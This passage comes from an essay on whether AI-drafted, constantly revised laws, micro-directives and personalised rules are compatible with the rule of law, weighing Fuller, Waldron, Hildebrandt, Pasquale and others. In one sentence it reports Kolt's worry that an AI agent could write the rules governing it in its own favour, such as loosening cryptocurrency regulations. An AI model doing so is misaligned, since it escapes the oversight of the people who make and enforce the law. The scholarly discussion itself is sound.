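3. Rules that AI systems constantly revise will not meet those conditions.
4. A government that enforces rules which cannot guide people is exercising arbitrary power.
5. So constantly revised rules are not law, and enforcing them is arbitrary power.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true. Each is somewhat persuasive, but the third is a prediction about institutions that don't yet exist.

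#### Must law guide people?

Fuller and Raz agreed that law should guide conduct, but some theories of law require less. For the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, whom Kolt discusses, laws are a sovereign's commands, backed by the ability and willingness to punish. A command that changes every hour could easily qualify as law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes looked at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of breaking it. But even the bad man needs to predict those consequences, and constant revision makes that harder.

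The first premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about the rule of law than as a definition of law. Hayek's formulation, that an act can be legal and still fall outside the rule of law, avoids the dispute with Austin. The difference could matter to a court deciding whether to enforce an hourly decree, but it matters much less to the people trying to live under the decree.

#### How long must a rule last?

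The second premise is sound as long as it includes the words "for as long as their plans require". When the current strengthens, a lifeguard replaces the yellow flag on a beach with a red one, and swimmers must stay out of the water. Nobody complains that this rule is unstable, because swimmers only need to know the flag's colour when they are about to swim. A requirement that all law change slowly would rule out the flag as well as a building code revised every hour.

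#### Will AI revision break the conditions?

ChatGPT drafted Kingsland's data-centre ordinance in under a minute, but the city took 76 days to pass it. Kolt's argument about stability gives little attention to this difference between how fast AI agents can write and how fast the law changes. Superhuman drafting makes the law unstable only if the enacting authority speeds up too, either by letting AI decide or by approving drafts that nobody has properly read. Neither is far-fetched, since the US Department of Transportation wants to produce rules quickly and in bulk. But governments would have to choose to do either.

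People can understand and obey a rule without knowing the reasons for it. A grocer can keep food below five degrees without knowing why the limit is five. But the reasons matter more when rules change fast, because they are the best guide to the next change. A grocer who knows that the limit is based on tests for bacteria can guess that a bad result will lower it. If nobody can follow the reasoning, every revision is a surprise, which makes frequent changes harder to live with.

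Kolt concedes in a footnote that AI agents might also make laws more consistent, which could strengthen the rule of law. But this benefit doesn't make up for lost stability. King Rex had already removed the contradictions from his code when the daily amendments ruined it.

The worry about impossible standards is the weakest of the four because it has little to do with revision. A slow human legislature can also demand the impossible, and an AI system could check whether people could comply with a draft. Still, Kolt's result could plausibly come about. Courts often judge carelessness by asking what precautions a reasonable person would have taken. If cheap software can monitor thousands of hazards, a court may come to expect a small bakery to run it, and the bakery could comply only by buying the software.

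Constant revision can also make compliance impossible when rules change faster than people can adapt to them. If a restaurant needs six weeks to install a ventilation system and the specification changes every four weeks, the restaurant will never comply with the current version, even though it could meet any one version given enough time.

Kolt overstates the case on generality and publicity, because a rule can change every minute and still be general and public. The beach flag adapts in real time, but it applies to every swimmer and everyone can see it. The same is true of a road toll that a published formula recalculates each minute from published traffic counts. Kolt uses "dynamic rules" for any rules that AI agents develop and that adapt in real time, including rules with no fixed formula. Some of these rules could fail seriously on generality or publicity. Without a formula, there may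 be no general rule to state, and if the formula is secret, people can't find the rule that governs them.

#### Is a consistent machine arbitrary?

One reply to the fourth premise is that a machine has no moods or friends, and it is hard to call it capricious if it gives the same command whenever the facts are the same. This answers the fear of whim, but Locke objected to decrees made "without having any measures set down" to guide and justify them. A machine-learning model may be very consistent, but its millions of numerical settings are not measures that a citizen can read, so Locke's objection still applies if nobody can find out in advance what it will command.

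Rules written by AI may also not be impartial. Kolt points out that an AI agent with influence over the rules that apply to it could write them in its own favour, for example by loosening cryptocurrency regulations that restrict its transactions. Kolt also expects many agents to share a handful of underlying models, so one model's bias could affect both how a law is drafted and how it is interpreted.

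### Human-made law already changes constantly

The main objection to this argument is that human legislators already revise the law all the time, and hardly anyone concludes that it isn't law. In *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code*, Brady (2026) counts 9,630 changes to the American federal tax code between 2000 and 2025, an average of 370 a year, or about one a day. Brady works for the research arm of a taxpayers' advocacy group that wants a simpler code, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the tax agency, had already described a similar pace in an earlier report, citing more than 5,900 changes since 2001.

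The British figures are larger because they cover the whole statute book. The King's Printer for Scotland, which publishes Scottish legislation, reports that editors of the UK's official legislation website recorded 28,887 amendments in the year to March 2025, about 79 a day. The same report gives 38,213 for the year before, but the King's Printer had earlier put that year's total at 52,493, so the apparent fall may not be real. Heavy amendment isn't new. The legal publisher Sweet & Maxwell counted 34,681 amendments in 2005 and 25,708 in 2011, according to Local Government Lawyer. The United Arab Emirates says it changed 90 per cent of its federal laws in four years, before its AI system was ready.

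These numbers rule out simply claiming that a system with daily amendments isn't a legal system. They do less to weaken the case against constantly revising each rule, because people plan around particular rules rather than the whole statute book.

The American tax code has about 4.26 million words, so 370 changes a year is roughly one for every 11,500 words. If each change affected one passage and the changes were spread evenly, a 1,000-word provision would change about once every eleven or twelve years. A machine that revised every provision weekly would change it about 600 times as often. Real amendments are spread unevenly, and some provisions change much more often than others, but the gap is still very large.

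Many of the changes are also technical or narrow, as Brady acknowledges. More than 90 per cent of American taxpayers now take the standard deduction, a flat amount that saves them from listing deductible expenses, so they can ignore any amendment that affects only those expenses. A change to the standard deduction affects nearly all taxpayers but also counts as one change.

Even so, human lawmakers sometimes change the law faster than its published text can be updated. According to the King's Printer for Scotland, only about 45 per cent of the revised legislation people viewed on the official website was current at the start of 2021–22, because amendments connected with Britain's departure from the European Union had piled up. Editors raised the share to 92 per cent by the end of that year. The King's Printer for Scotland's *Activities and developments* gives a figure of 97.57 per cent for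 the end of 2024–25. During the backlog, people could still look up the law, but the text they found often left out recent changes.

Weak enforcement makes this confusion easier to bear. A shop that follows last year's labelling rule in good faith will often go unpunished, because no inspector checks every label. Kolt expects AI agents to make "perfect enforcement" possible, with authorities detecting and punishing even the smallest breach. Honest mistakes about which version of a rule is in force could then cost the shop money every time. Fast-changing human law has been tolerable while officials missed most small violations, but it may not be under perfect enforcement.

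### Total and partial failure

A system of rules can fail considerably and still count as law. In 1958 Fuller explained when he would deny the name to a dictatorship such as Nazi Germany. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind a regime whose judges generally disregarded the terms of its laws, which habitually cured its own illegalities with retroactive statutes, and which used terror in the streets when even the pretence of legality got in its way. He would withhold the name only "when all these things have become true". He later held that failing any one requirement for law was enough, but the failure still had to be complete.

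Most failures fall well short of that. In 2026 the US National Taxpayer Advocate said that many of the previous year's complex tax changes applied retroactively, as Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS* reports. Those changes fail the test of prospectivity, but the tax code is still law, and people can rely on most of it. Likewise, the backlog on the British website was only a partial failure of publicity. A government could also run one completely lawless scheme, say for parking, inside a legal system that otherwise worked well. The claim that constantly revised rules are not law may then be true of that scheme without being true of the whole legal system.

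For AI-drafted amendments, the argument usually shows a partial failure at most. A human legislature still enacts them, which answers Locke's objection to a legislature handing over its power, and each amendment can be public and prospective. Madison's complaint grows stronger the more often the rules are revised. The failure becomes total only when people can no longer learn one version before the next replaces it, or when officials change the rules so freely that the rules no longer restrain them. Human enactment would do little to remedy that failure, since Rex enacted his daily amendments himself.

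How far the argument applies to a dynamic rule depends on the rule's formula. It barely applies to inflation-linked tax bands, but people can't plan around a formula that is too complicated to predict. If the formula is also secret, the rule fails the requirement that law be public, and Kolt's charge of arbitrary power fits.

Micro-directives are the most vulnerable to this objection. A machine given only a goal such as "reduce deaths" comes close to Hayek's board that may do what it pleases, because nobody can tell when it has exceeded its authority. But a legislature could bind the machine with stable general rules of the kind Raz said must govern particular orders. For example, it could limit the machine to setting speeds between 50 and 80 kilometres an hour, require it to set the same speed for every car on the same stretch of road, and forbid penalties for disobeying a command the driver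 never received.

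## The case that AI can make fast-changing rules easier to follow

King Rex's subjects could not keep up with his daily amendments because they had to find, read and remember each one. Several legal scholars think computers can now do most of that work. If a car shows the speed limit as the driver turns onto a road, it hardly matters to the driver that the limit was different an hour ago. People might even find such rules easier to follow than today's rules, which change more slowly but which most people have never read.

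### Rules, standards and what each costs

The argument starts from the choice between a precise rule, such as a limit of 65 miles an hour, and a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". The limit is clear, but it is too high for an icy night and too low for an empty road at noon. The standard suits both conditions, but drivers may learn what it required only when a judge decides their case. In the 1990s, Montana replaced its numerical limit with a reasonable-speed standard, which led to a lot of litigation. The state's supreme court then struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of their duties, as Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* recounts.

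Robinson's *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law* (2017) summarises the usual economic account of the choice between rules and standards, which comes from the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. Rules cost more to write than standards, because drafters have to think through the cases beforehand, but they cost less to enforce. Under a standard, courts have to work out the meaning case by case, and people pay lawyers to guess what a court will say. Rules therefore suit conduct that many people repeat in much the same way, while standards suit rare and varied conduct.

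Rules also catch people they weren't meant for. Robinson describes a New Zealand law that taxed the profit on land if the owner sold it within two years. The older standard applied only to people who had bought land in order to resell it. Under the two-year rule, the tax office no longer had to prove why the seller had bought the land, but someone who sold a plot after 18 months to pay a hospital bill could owe the tax.

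A legislature could add exceptions until the rule fitted every case. But Kaplow argued that if it costs too much to find out what a complicated law requires, people ignore the details and accept liability for the average harm. The extra precision then makes the law more expensive to apply without changing anyone's behaviour. Precision is useful only if people can afford to find out what the law requires, and computers might lower that cost.

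### Commands that arrive before the act

In their 2017 article *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett claim that micro-directives would avoid the trade-off altogether. A machine with a goal, such as the best balance of safety and travel time, would predict the results of different speeds in different conditions and compile a catalogue of commands. When sensors report the conditions on a particular road, the machine would select the matching command and show it on the dashboard before the driver has to obey it.

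Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes an example in which a driver with twelve years' experience gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles an hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. No legislator had to anticipate those conditions.

Robinson imagines a speed limit that depends on the hour, three kinds of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving history, which makes 24 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 1,080 different limits. No legislature would write them all out, and no driver could learn them, but drivers wouldn't need to if they were shown only the limit that applied at that moment.

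Casey and Niblett argue that a machine's predictions can replace traditional rules and standards without being perfect. In passages that Robinson quotes, they compare two systems for predicting whether a patient needs surgery. If the predictions are bad, they argue, the regulator should keep the standard and judge doctors case by case. If the predictions are accurate, they should become the law, and a doctor who follows them will know that he or she can't be held liable for doing so. At some level of accuracy between the two, the machine becomes "good enough" that the drawbacks of traditional rules and standards outweigh their benefits.

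They also respond to the worry about generality by arguing that "the legislation remains constant" while the command changes with conditions. On their view, the general law is the goal and the commands merely apply it. This works reasonably well for Robinson's 1,080 limits. A government could print them in a table, any two drivers in the same conditions and with the same grade of history would get the same limit, and a court could check a command against the table. The argument works much less well for a statistical model with hundreds of inputs, where each command might apply to only one person on one occasion.

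### One formula for everyone, or a rule for each person

McGinnis and Wasick (2015), in *Law's Algorithm*, place more hope in dynamic rules. Their example, which Eliot quotes, is the indexing of American tax brackets to inflation. In the 1970s, inflation kept pushing people into higher tax brackets even though their pay bought no more than before, and Congress often had to adjust the brackets. A 1981 act tied the brackets to inflation, which removed this reason for amending the law and gave taxpayers automatic changes in place of a series of less predictable ones.

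Dynamic rules are easiest to defend on generality, because one formula applies to every taxpayer. But as Robinson points out, many prediction models keep learning from new data, so the formula changes along with its results. Lawmakers could freeze the model, but it would become less accurate and they would have to replace it from time to time. Taxpayers would then face ordinary amendments again, each of which might change thousands of results at once.

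McGinnis and Wasick think computers could also rescue standards such as Montana's. In Law & Liberty, McGinnis describes an app that would predict what speed the law would treat as reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day. Drivers would have the notice that Montana's court found missing. Unlike a micro-directive, the app's number would only be a forecast of the law. A driver who followed a wrong forecast might still get a fine, unless the legislature made reliance on the app a defence.

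Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Ariel Porat of Tel Aviv University propose varying the law from person to person. In *Personalized law* (2021), they propose replacing the "reasonable person", the test courts use to judge carelessness, with a "reasonable you". A highly skilled doctor, for example, would have to meet a higher standard of care. Ben-Shahar's other examples, in *What Is Personalized Law?* (2022), include a driving age that depends on a personal safety score and a longer period to cancel a contract for people who are prone to mistakes.

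Ben-Shahar says that each person would receive "their own singular rule", which seems to end generality. He answers that ignoring relevant differences between people is itself unjust, and quotes the American judge Felix Frankfurter, who saw no greater inequality than "the equal treatment of unequals". Existing law already sorts people by giving company directors, landlords and minors separate duties. Ben-Shahar argues that finer sorting would be fairer than treating everyone in a group alike, because age or sex would be at most one of many factors and carry little weight. On this defence, the list of factors and the way the law combines them remain general.

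Ben-Shahar accepts that personalised law has limits. It is poorly suited to constitutional rights, and it is hard to apply to privacy or mental health, where the information is sensitive and difficult to verify. It also must not label people as more dangerous because of past discrimination against them, which is hard to ensure. Robinson cites software used in Florida to predict crime. The software had no data on race, but it did have data on matters such as whether a person's relatives had been in prison, and it wrongly identified black people as future offenders almost twice as often as white people.

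Robinson finds no clear rule for which distinctions are acceptable, but suggests that people shouldn't be judged unfairly on something they can't change, especially when the consequences are serious. That test would easily allow a longer cancellation period, but it would rule out giving someone a lower speed limit because their brother has a prison record.

Supporters also think personal rules would be easier to anticipate, because people know more about themselves than about the average person. A reckless driver can expect a strict limit. But Robinson reports that buying birdseed, or felt pads for furniture legs, indicates low credit risk. If a safety score relied on connections like these, knowing themselves would do little to help people predict their own rules. The uncertainty is worst when the law sorts people by their past choices, since nobody making a choice today can tell how much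 weight the model will give it in five years.

People also need to know the rules that bind others. A cyclist turning across traffic wants to know roughly how fast the oncoming car may go, and a roadside sign can't show this if every driver has a different limit. Ben-Shahar lists social coordination among the questions facing personalised law, and on the roads, coordination seems a good reason to vary limits by weather rather than by driver. Personalised law would also require the state to have a lot of data about everyone, which explains the worry about a "Big Brotherly invasion of privacy" in UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?*

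### A speed limit and a factory

A timely command helps most when people need the rule only at the moment they act, as with the flag on a beach. Suppose fog comes in over a motorway, an electronic sign lowers the limit from 110 kilometres an hour to 80, and drivers slow down. The sign could change forty times a day without making the law harder to obey, provided drivers can see it, have time to brake, and are liable only for exceeding the limit they saw.

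Even drivers make some long-term plans that depend on speed limits. If someone is choosing a house 40 kilometres from work, the drive will take 30 minutes at 80 kilometres an hour and 40 minutes at 60. But they need only a rough average to decide, and they can probably get one from last year's limits.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build a factory that will cost 100 million and, under today's emissions limit, bring in 10 million a year for twenty years. Before interest, the firm would gain 100 million. If a machine tightens the limit after five years, the firm will have to spend 20 million on a filter, and running the filter will cut its yearly income to 8 million. It would then take in 170 million over the twenty years against costs of 120 million, so its gain would fall to 50 million. After interest at 5 per cent a year, the factory would make money under the first limit and lose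 money under the change.

A display that shows only the current limit can't solve this problem, since daily updates over twenty years would produce about 7,300 limits. Robinson explains that nobody can know in advance what data the model will use to refine its predictions, so people have to guess. He expects an established model to change slowly, because a little new data won't shift it much. But he adds that even gradual change matters for long-term planning, and that a sudden outside event could still change the law sharply.

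In another passage that Robinson quotes, Casey and Niblett accept that frequent changes may discourage investment. But they argue that a smart machine could count what people had spent relying on the old rule when it looked for the best overall result. In the factory's case, it would tighten the limit only if the cleaner air was worth more than the filter and the lost income.

That would be better than ignoring the firm's losses, but the firm still wouldn't know which limit will apply in year six, only that its losses will count in a calculation that may go against it. The machine would also have to estimate how much investment the fear of change prevents, which is hard because factories that were never built leave few traces in the data. Lawmakers could give the firm more certainty by forbidding the machine to tighten the limit for an existing plant for fifteen years, but the stability would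 come from that prohibition rather than from the machine's skill at optimising.

### Human limits and the value of general rules

Chiao (2024), a professor at the University of Toronto, went further in a lecture at Oxford. According to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), the value of governing people by law depends on general facts about people. They can retain and process only so much information, are prone to bias, favouritism and arbitrariness, and struggle to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. General rules help them work around these weaknesses.

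Advanced AI systems don't share people's limits, so Chiao thinks they have less reason to value the rule of law. They might also help people overcome those limits without relying on general rules. Chiao sees the rule of law as a kind of social technology whose value may diminish as other technologies take over its main functions.

This case is partly persuasive. General rules are appealing partly because they are easier to remember, as when all shops share one closing time instead of each having its own. But people already fail to keep track of the law as it stands. Robinson recounts a 2008 English appeal in which the judges and parties discovered, on the eve of judgment, that newer regulations had made the ones they were debating irrelevant. Lord Justice Toulson remarked that courts are often "unable to discover what the law is". A good search tool would have found the newer regulations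 in seconds.

But the argument works better for publicity and clarity than for stability. People want stable rules partly because they forget things, but also because they can't see the future. Suppose a company run entirely by machines, with perfect memory and unlimited attention, is considering the same factory. It faces the same problem as the human firm, because its memory can't include rules that haven't been made yet.

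A machine without human limits can still have limits of its own. The Florida software's mistakes, for example, fell more heavily on one group than another. People would also need protection from whoever controls the machine. Locke feared an armed ruler who makes up decrees, and his fear would apply even if the subjects could remember every decree.

### Software that checks each act against current law

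If AI agents do more of people's buying, selling and form-filling, they could look up the law every time they act. O'Keefe (2025), in *Law-following AI*, wants agents designed to obey human laws, because agents that can do expert work on a computer will also be able to use one to break the law. Noam Kolt, who fears that superhuman lawmakers will make the law unstable, is also a lead author of a survey of such designs. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI system could work out which country's law applies by consulting regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law while it is running.

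*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system, in which a registry would link each AI agent to a person or company. A machine-readable legal document would govern the agent, and software would check the agent's acts against it as they happened. A clause in the document could incorporate the statutes, regulations and court decisions that applied to each act, as they stood at the time.

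Purchasing software can follow a rule that changed a minute ago as easily as an old one. Suppose a regulator cuts the largest permitted order of a scarce antibiotic from 500 packs to 200 at noon, and a pharmacy's purchasing software tries to order 300 packs at 12:01. The software finds the new limit and blocks the order. A human buyer who hadn't heard about the change might easily have broken the rule.

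If the pharmacy promised a hospital 300 packs by Friday, it now can't deliver them, even though its agent has obeyed the law. Automatic compliance prevents accidental breaches, but the pharmacy's promise depended on a rule that has since changed. The law would also have to specify which moment counts if the agent placed the order at 11:59 and the supplier accepted it at 12:02.

Software can easily apply a limit of 200 packs, but to apply a duty to "take reasonable care" it has to predict what a court would say, which is the same problem McGinnis's speed app has. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among the limits of their plan. A business dealing with an unregistered agent or an ordinary person, for example, couldn't assume that the other side had checked anything. Testing the plan in practice also remains an open question.

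### Unusual cases and the choice of goal

A catalogue of commands is likely to be least reliable in unusual cases, because the machine has few examples to learn from. Finer tailoring leaves fewer examples for each case. If a million recorded journeys fell evenly across Robinson's 1,080 combinations, each would have about 926 journeys. Adding ten age bands for drivers would cut the average to about 93, and then adding ten types of car would cut it to about nine. A statistical model can use data from similar cases, but that is riskier for people who don't resemble many others.

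Standards handle odd cases better, because a judge can look at the facts afterwards. A driver who ignores the 51.2 limit to get a bleeding passenger to hospital may have acted reasonably. Casey and Niblett see little need for such judgments once the predictions are accurate, but if the surgery system is right 99 per cent of the time, it still gets 100 of every 10,000 commands wrong. Doctors who follow those commands are safe from liability, so the patients bear any loss unless somebody else compensates them. The system might still make far fewer mistakes than doctors do. Even so, it would be sensible to let people disobey a command in an emergency and justify themselves later, although that would bring back the old standard for the hardest cases.

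The machine also needs a precise goal. If its only instruction were to minimise road deaths, it could set every limit at zero, so someone has to decide how much delay a saved life is worth. Suppose lowering the limit from 80 to 70 kilometres an hour on a 14-kilometre road with 20,000 drivers a day would save one life a year. It would also add a minute and a half to each journey, or 182,500 hours a year in total. The machine would keep the limit at 80 if it were set to count a life as equal to 150,000 hours of delay, and lower it to 70 if the figure were 200,000.

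Legislators can now vote for a speed limit of 70 without stating such a figure. Making them state it could be an improvement, since the public could argue about it openly. But many legislators would rather not state it, and an engineer might end up choosing it. Anyone who later changed the figure could alter the limit on every road in the country overnight, while the legislation, as Casey and Niblett put it, remained constant. Robinson leaves the choice of goal to the lawmaker and assumes for the sake of argument that the algorithm is highly accurate. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but a government could choose a bad goal and use an inaccurate algorithm. Ben-Shahar asks whether personalised commands might let governments pursue bad policies by stealth, since few people would see anyone's commands but their own.

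### Being told what to do and knowing the rule

People who rely on commands depend on whoever supplies them. If the dashboard goes blank, a driver who knows the usual speed limits can still drive lawfully, but one who has only followed the display has to guess. McGinnis and Wasick, whom Robinson quotes, expect that a sufficiently good legal search engine "will effectively become the law". The company running it could then change the law in practice by updating its software, even if its advice had been accurate until then.

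Casey and Niblett themselves warn of a worse outcome, a "dystopian vision", quoted by Eliot, in which the system tells a doctor that an operation would be negligent and also automatically switches off the equipment needed to perform it. A doctor who saw that the system was wrong would have no way to disobey. Software that blocks an AI agent's orders has the same weakness, though a delayed shipment is usually easier to put right than a missed operation.

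Even an accurate command gives a person less than a rule does. Suppose a tenant pays 600 a month, the heating fails for two days in a 30-day month, and an app says that the tenant may hold back 40. The tenant can act on that, but a tenant who knows the rule, that rent falls in proportion to the days without heating, can also work out next month's rent, explain the rule to a neighbour, and notice if the app has counted only one day. That tenant can also argue that a barely warm radiator doesn't count as heating.

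In 1761 the English judge Lord Mansfield said that merchants' daily dealings should depend on rules "easily learned and easily retained", and not on "subtleties and niceties". Commands on a screen wouldn't meet that standard, because they leave people with nothing to retain. Robinson answers that law is already too complex for many people, and that a system that plainly answered questions about their own situation would make it much more accessible. That is a good answer for a tenant who has never read a housing statute and can't afford a lawyer, because the realistic alternative to a command may be no help at all.

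Because the rent rule fits in one sentence, the app could also display it below the figure of 40. A model with hundreds of inputs may have no rule that short.

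## The case that predictability is not enough

Suppose the factory's owners knew, before they built it, every emissions limit a machine would set over its first twenty years. They could decide whether to build and when to buy the filter, and they would have no reason to complain about instability. Several legal scholars have given reasons to think that people could have this much notice of every command the state would ever send them and still lack the rule of law, because the commands might leave them nothing to decide and they might have no right to be heard when they objected.

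### Baselines and orders

Fuller distinguished managerial direction, in which managers instruct subordinates to achieve the manager's goals, from law, which sets limits within which people pursue their own. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2024), he wrote that a person living under law "will not be told at each turn what to do". A yearly cap on a factory's sulphur emissions is law in this sense, because the owners can choose whether to meet it by burning cleaner fuel, fitting a filter or closing on Sundays. An order to run the second boiler at 60 per cent from noon until two would be managerial direction even if the owners knew about it twenty years ahead, because it leaves them no choice about how to comply.

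As the philosopher David Luban (2000) explains in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, Fuller thought managerial direction was legitimate in many everyday settings, where subordinates share their superior's aims. Pilots, for example, don't resent air traffic controllers directing them minute by minute, because they also want to land safely. But managers may depart from their own general instructions whenever circumstances require, so they don't owe their staff generality or congruence.

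On Luban's reading, people who choose to govern by general rules accept some loss of efficiency for moral reasons. They assume that the governed can understand rules, have their own plans and will mostly comply without a supervisor. Luban compares them to a teacher who questions a large class instead of lecturing, covering less material so that the students learn to reason for themselves. This also explains why Fuller found Hart's comparison with poisoning so odd, since a poisoner has no reason to pick a less effective method out of respect for the victim.

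If Fuller was right, making micro-directives more accurate doesn't answer the objection, since he thought lawmakers should give up some accuracy and efficiency. But some micro-directives may not be managerial. A speed cap lets the driver choose the destination, and it falls on the permissive, "thou shalt not" side of the line DBx draws between "thou shalt not" and "thou must". Casey and Niblett would also protect a doctor from liability for obeying a command, which binds the authority in a way that a manager's instruction need not.

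Still, the driver gets a new instruction at almost every turn, and can't work out the next one without the machine. Prohibitions can also add up to management. If the system capped the driver's speed, closed all routes but one and allowed departure only between 8:10 and 8:15, it would be more or less managing the driver as an employee. A command telling a surgeon to operate is managerial on its own, because it prescribes the act. Most micro-directives are probably managerial, and speed limits are the best candidates for an exception.

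That might be acceptable if governments called it management and used it where people share the goal, as pilots do. Fuller worried about authorities who claim the respect people have for law without accepting the limits law places on them. *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin* (Fuller, 1965) borrows an example from a sociologist's study of an American federal agency. A notice in the washroom forbade staff to use more than one paper towel. Everyone ignored it, including senior officials, but an employee who had quarrelled with superiors was reprimanded for taking a second one. A person subject to hundreds of commands a day will break some of them, which would give officials many more chances to punish people selectively.

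### The right to argue back

Fuller complained in the same reply about books that depict law as "a one-way projection of power downward". But his eight requirements include almost nothing about what people may do when an official applies a rule to them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, thinks this leaves out much of what people want when they demand the rule of law. In Pakistan, people were protesting against the sacking of judges, and advocates for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay wanted hearings. Waldron observes that the detainees needed clear rules to have something to argue from before a tribunal, not to plan their conduct.

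Waldron therefore lists ten procedural requirements alongside Fuller's eight. Before a government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss, the person should get a hearing before an impartial tribunal, with an independent and legally trained judge. The person should be present, have a lawyer and time to prepare, and be able to question witnesses, offer evidence and argue about the law. The government must have gathered its evidence properly. The tribunal must give reasons that respond to what it heard, and the person should have a right to some form of appeal to a higher tribunal.

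A machine could make correct decisions without doing any of this. Waldron criticises Hart for defining courts by their output, which is an authoritative ruling on whether someone broke a rule. That definition would include a secret tribunal that never heard the accused, or a server that compares speed readings with speed limits. Waldron objects that people can explain themselves, so officials shouldn't treat them like "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house".

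The right to argue about the law itself matters most when rules change quickly. Suppose a city bans "commercial activity" in its parks and fines a music teacher for giving a lesson on a bench. The teacher points out that the city's licensing bylaw uses the same phrase only for selling goods from a stall, and argues that it should have the same meaning in the ban. The teacher is making a claim about what the law already is, based on how its parts fit together, rather than asking for a new rule.

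This kind of argument works only if the parts stay in place long enough to be compared. If software rewrites both bylaws every week, the teacher can still argue about the wording on the day of the lesson, but there may be no settled pattern to appeal to. A ruling for the teacher would only clarify a text the city had already replaced. If a machine sends the teacher only the command "stop playing", there is no wording to interpret.

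Waldron admits that allowing argument makes the law less certain. If lawyers can dispute what "commercial activity" means, nobody who reads the bylaw can be sure how a court will apply it. He thinks this tension is largely unavoidable, because the rule of law requires both certainty and a chance to argue. A supporter of Hayek might conclude that hearings are part of the problem. Waldron replies that someone independent enough to want to know the rules in advance won't always accept an accusation meekly. That seems right about people, but it doesn't settle how much certainty they should give up.

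Waldron's later work conflicts more sharply with micro-directives. According to Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, a review of his book on the subject, he holds that the modern rule of law depends on standards such as reasonableness as much as on rules. A lawmaker who tells people to drive reasonably trusts them to think about what that requires. Casey and Niblett want to replace such standards with commands. Drivers would no longer have to work out what is reasonable, but lawmakers would also no longer trust them to do so.

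The philosopher John Tasioulas, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, favours a formal rather than procedural conception of the rule of law for judging the use of AI, and treats the rule of law as one value among others. The missing hearing could then count as a failure of justice or dignity rather than of the rule of law. This may distinguish the concepts more clearly, but the music teacher would still have paid a fine without being able to object.

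### Rules in words and rules in code

The Brussels legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt thinks the problem lies in the material from which people make rules. Her lecture slides, *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (Hildebrandt, 2021), start from the claims that legal judgment is not computable, that people can make it computable anyway, and that different ways of doing so have different consequences. She argues that written legal norms are ambiguous, allow several interpretations and are "thus contestable".

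Although Fuller's list would count ambiguity as a defect, Hildebrandt sees it as a safeguard, because under the rule of law whoever enacts a text doesn't decide what it means. Suppose a statute reduces a housing benefit for people who share a "household". To automate the payments, a programmer has to define the word using available data, and chooses everyone registered at the same address. Two flatmates who share only a kitchen then lose part of their benefit. Under the statute they could argue that they aren't a household, but the software gives them no way to make that argument, and they may never learn that a programmer made the choice.

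Hildebrandt thinks such choices can have larger political effects than much of what parliaments discuss, and that a human "in the loop" is therefore not enough. An official who reviews the flatmates' case sees two names at one address and confirms the reduction without considering what counts as a household. The United Arab Emirates has promised to keep humans at every critical point, but the same problem would arise there if the critical choice were how its system measured a law's success.

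Law written in words can also adapt without amendment. In a 2021 blog post for COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, Hildebrandt gives the example of privacy. The law once protected it mainly by keeping intruders out of people's homes, but a phone now reveals far more than a search of the home would. Judges can extend the right to cover phones by asking what privacy people can reasonably expect, though Hildebrandt accepts that new technology may also require new legislation.

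A definition based on registered addresses can't adapt in that way, so someone has to reprogram it when living arrangements change. Some of the apparent need for constant revision may therefore come from turning open concepts into exact ones.

Still, Hildebrandt's contrast isn't absolute. Lawmakers wrote rules that leave little to interpret, such as a speed limit of 80, long before anyone automated them. If the statute still has priority over the software, the flatmates can also ask a court to overrule the programmer's definition. An AI-drafted amendment is ordinary text, as open to dispute as any other. The argument applies most clearly where the computed result is final. It could also apply to a language model that works entirely in words, if the government used the same model to draft a law and to decide what it meant.

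### Someone who has to answer

The law professor Frank Pasquale argues that contestable wording isn't enough without somebody who must respond. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), he says a responsible person has to state the reasons for a legal decision in language. His example is a red-light camera that issues a fine with no right of appeal, which is then automatically deducted from the motorist's bank account. Because no official's bias affects the decision, an enthusiast could call it the purest form of government by law and not by men.

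Pasquale replies that this merely moves responsibility from judges and regulators to the people who write the code. He wants a further principle, "a rule of persons, not machines", under which particular people must explain what the software decides. According to the abstract of a talk also called *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, mistakes may never come to light without appeals and explanations. If the camera misreads a number plate, the wrong motorist might notice the missing money weeks later and have nobody to write to.

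It is hard to say who would be responsible for a micro-directive. The legislator voted only for a goal, the engineer chose the data, and a company may have supplied the model, so each could plausibly blame the others. Pasquale warns that software sold directly to the public can already mislead users about their rights, while its terms of service rule out compensation.

He accepts some automation, such as a chatbot that issues fishing licences, and he wants software that helps lawyers rather than replacing them. The demand for a responsible person should probably be stronger when more is at stake. Someone who loses a licence or a home needs a named official to explain the decision, while few people need one to explain a motorway sign.

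### What slow lawmaking is for

The factory's owners might know every future limit and still have had no say in any of them. Aristotle thought that laws had an advantage over court decisions because people make them "after long consideration", while judges have to decide at short notice. Waldron adds that citizens rely on legislatures' procedures to know when they can hope to influence a bill. If a parliament debates a bill three times over two months, a shopkeeper who dislikes a clause has time to hear about it, find others who agree and write to a member, but the shopkeeper can only complain afterwards if a machine revises the rule overnight.

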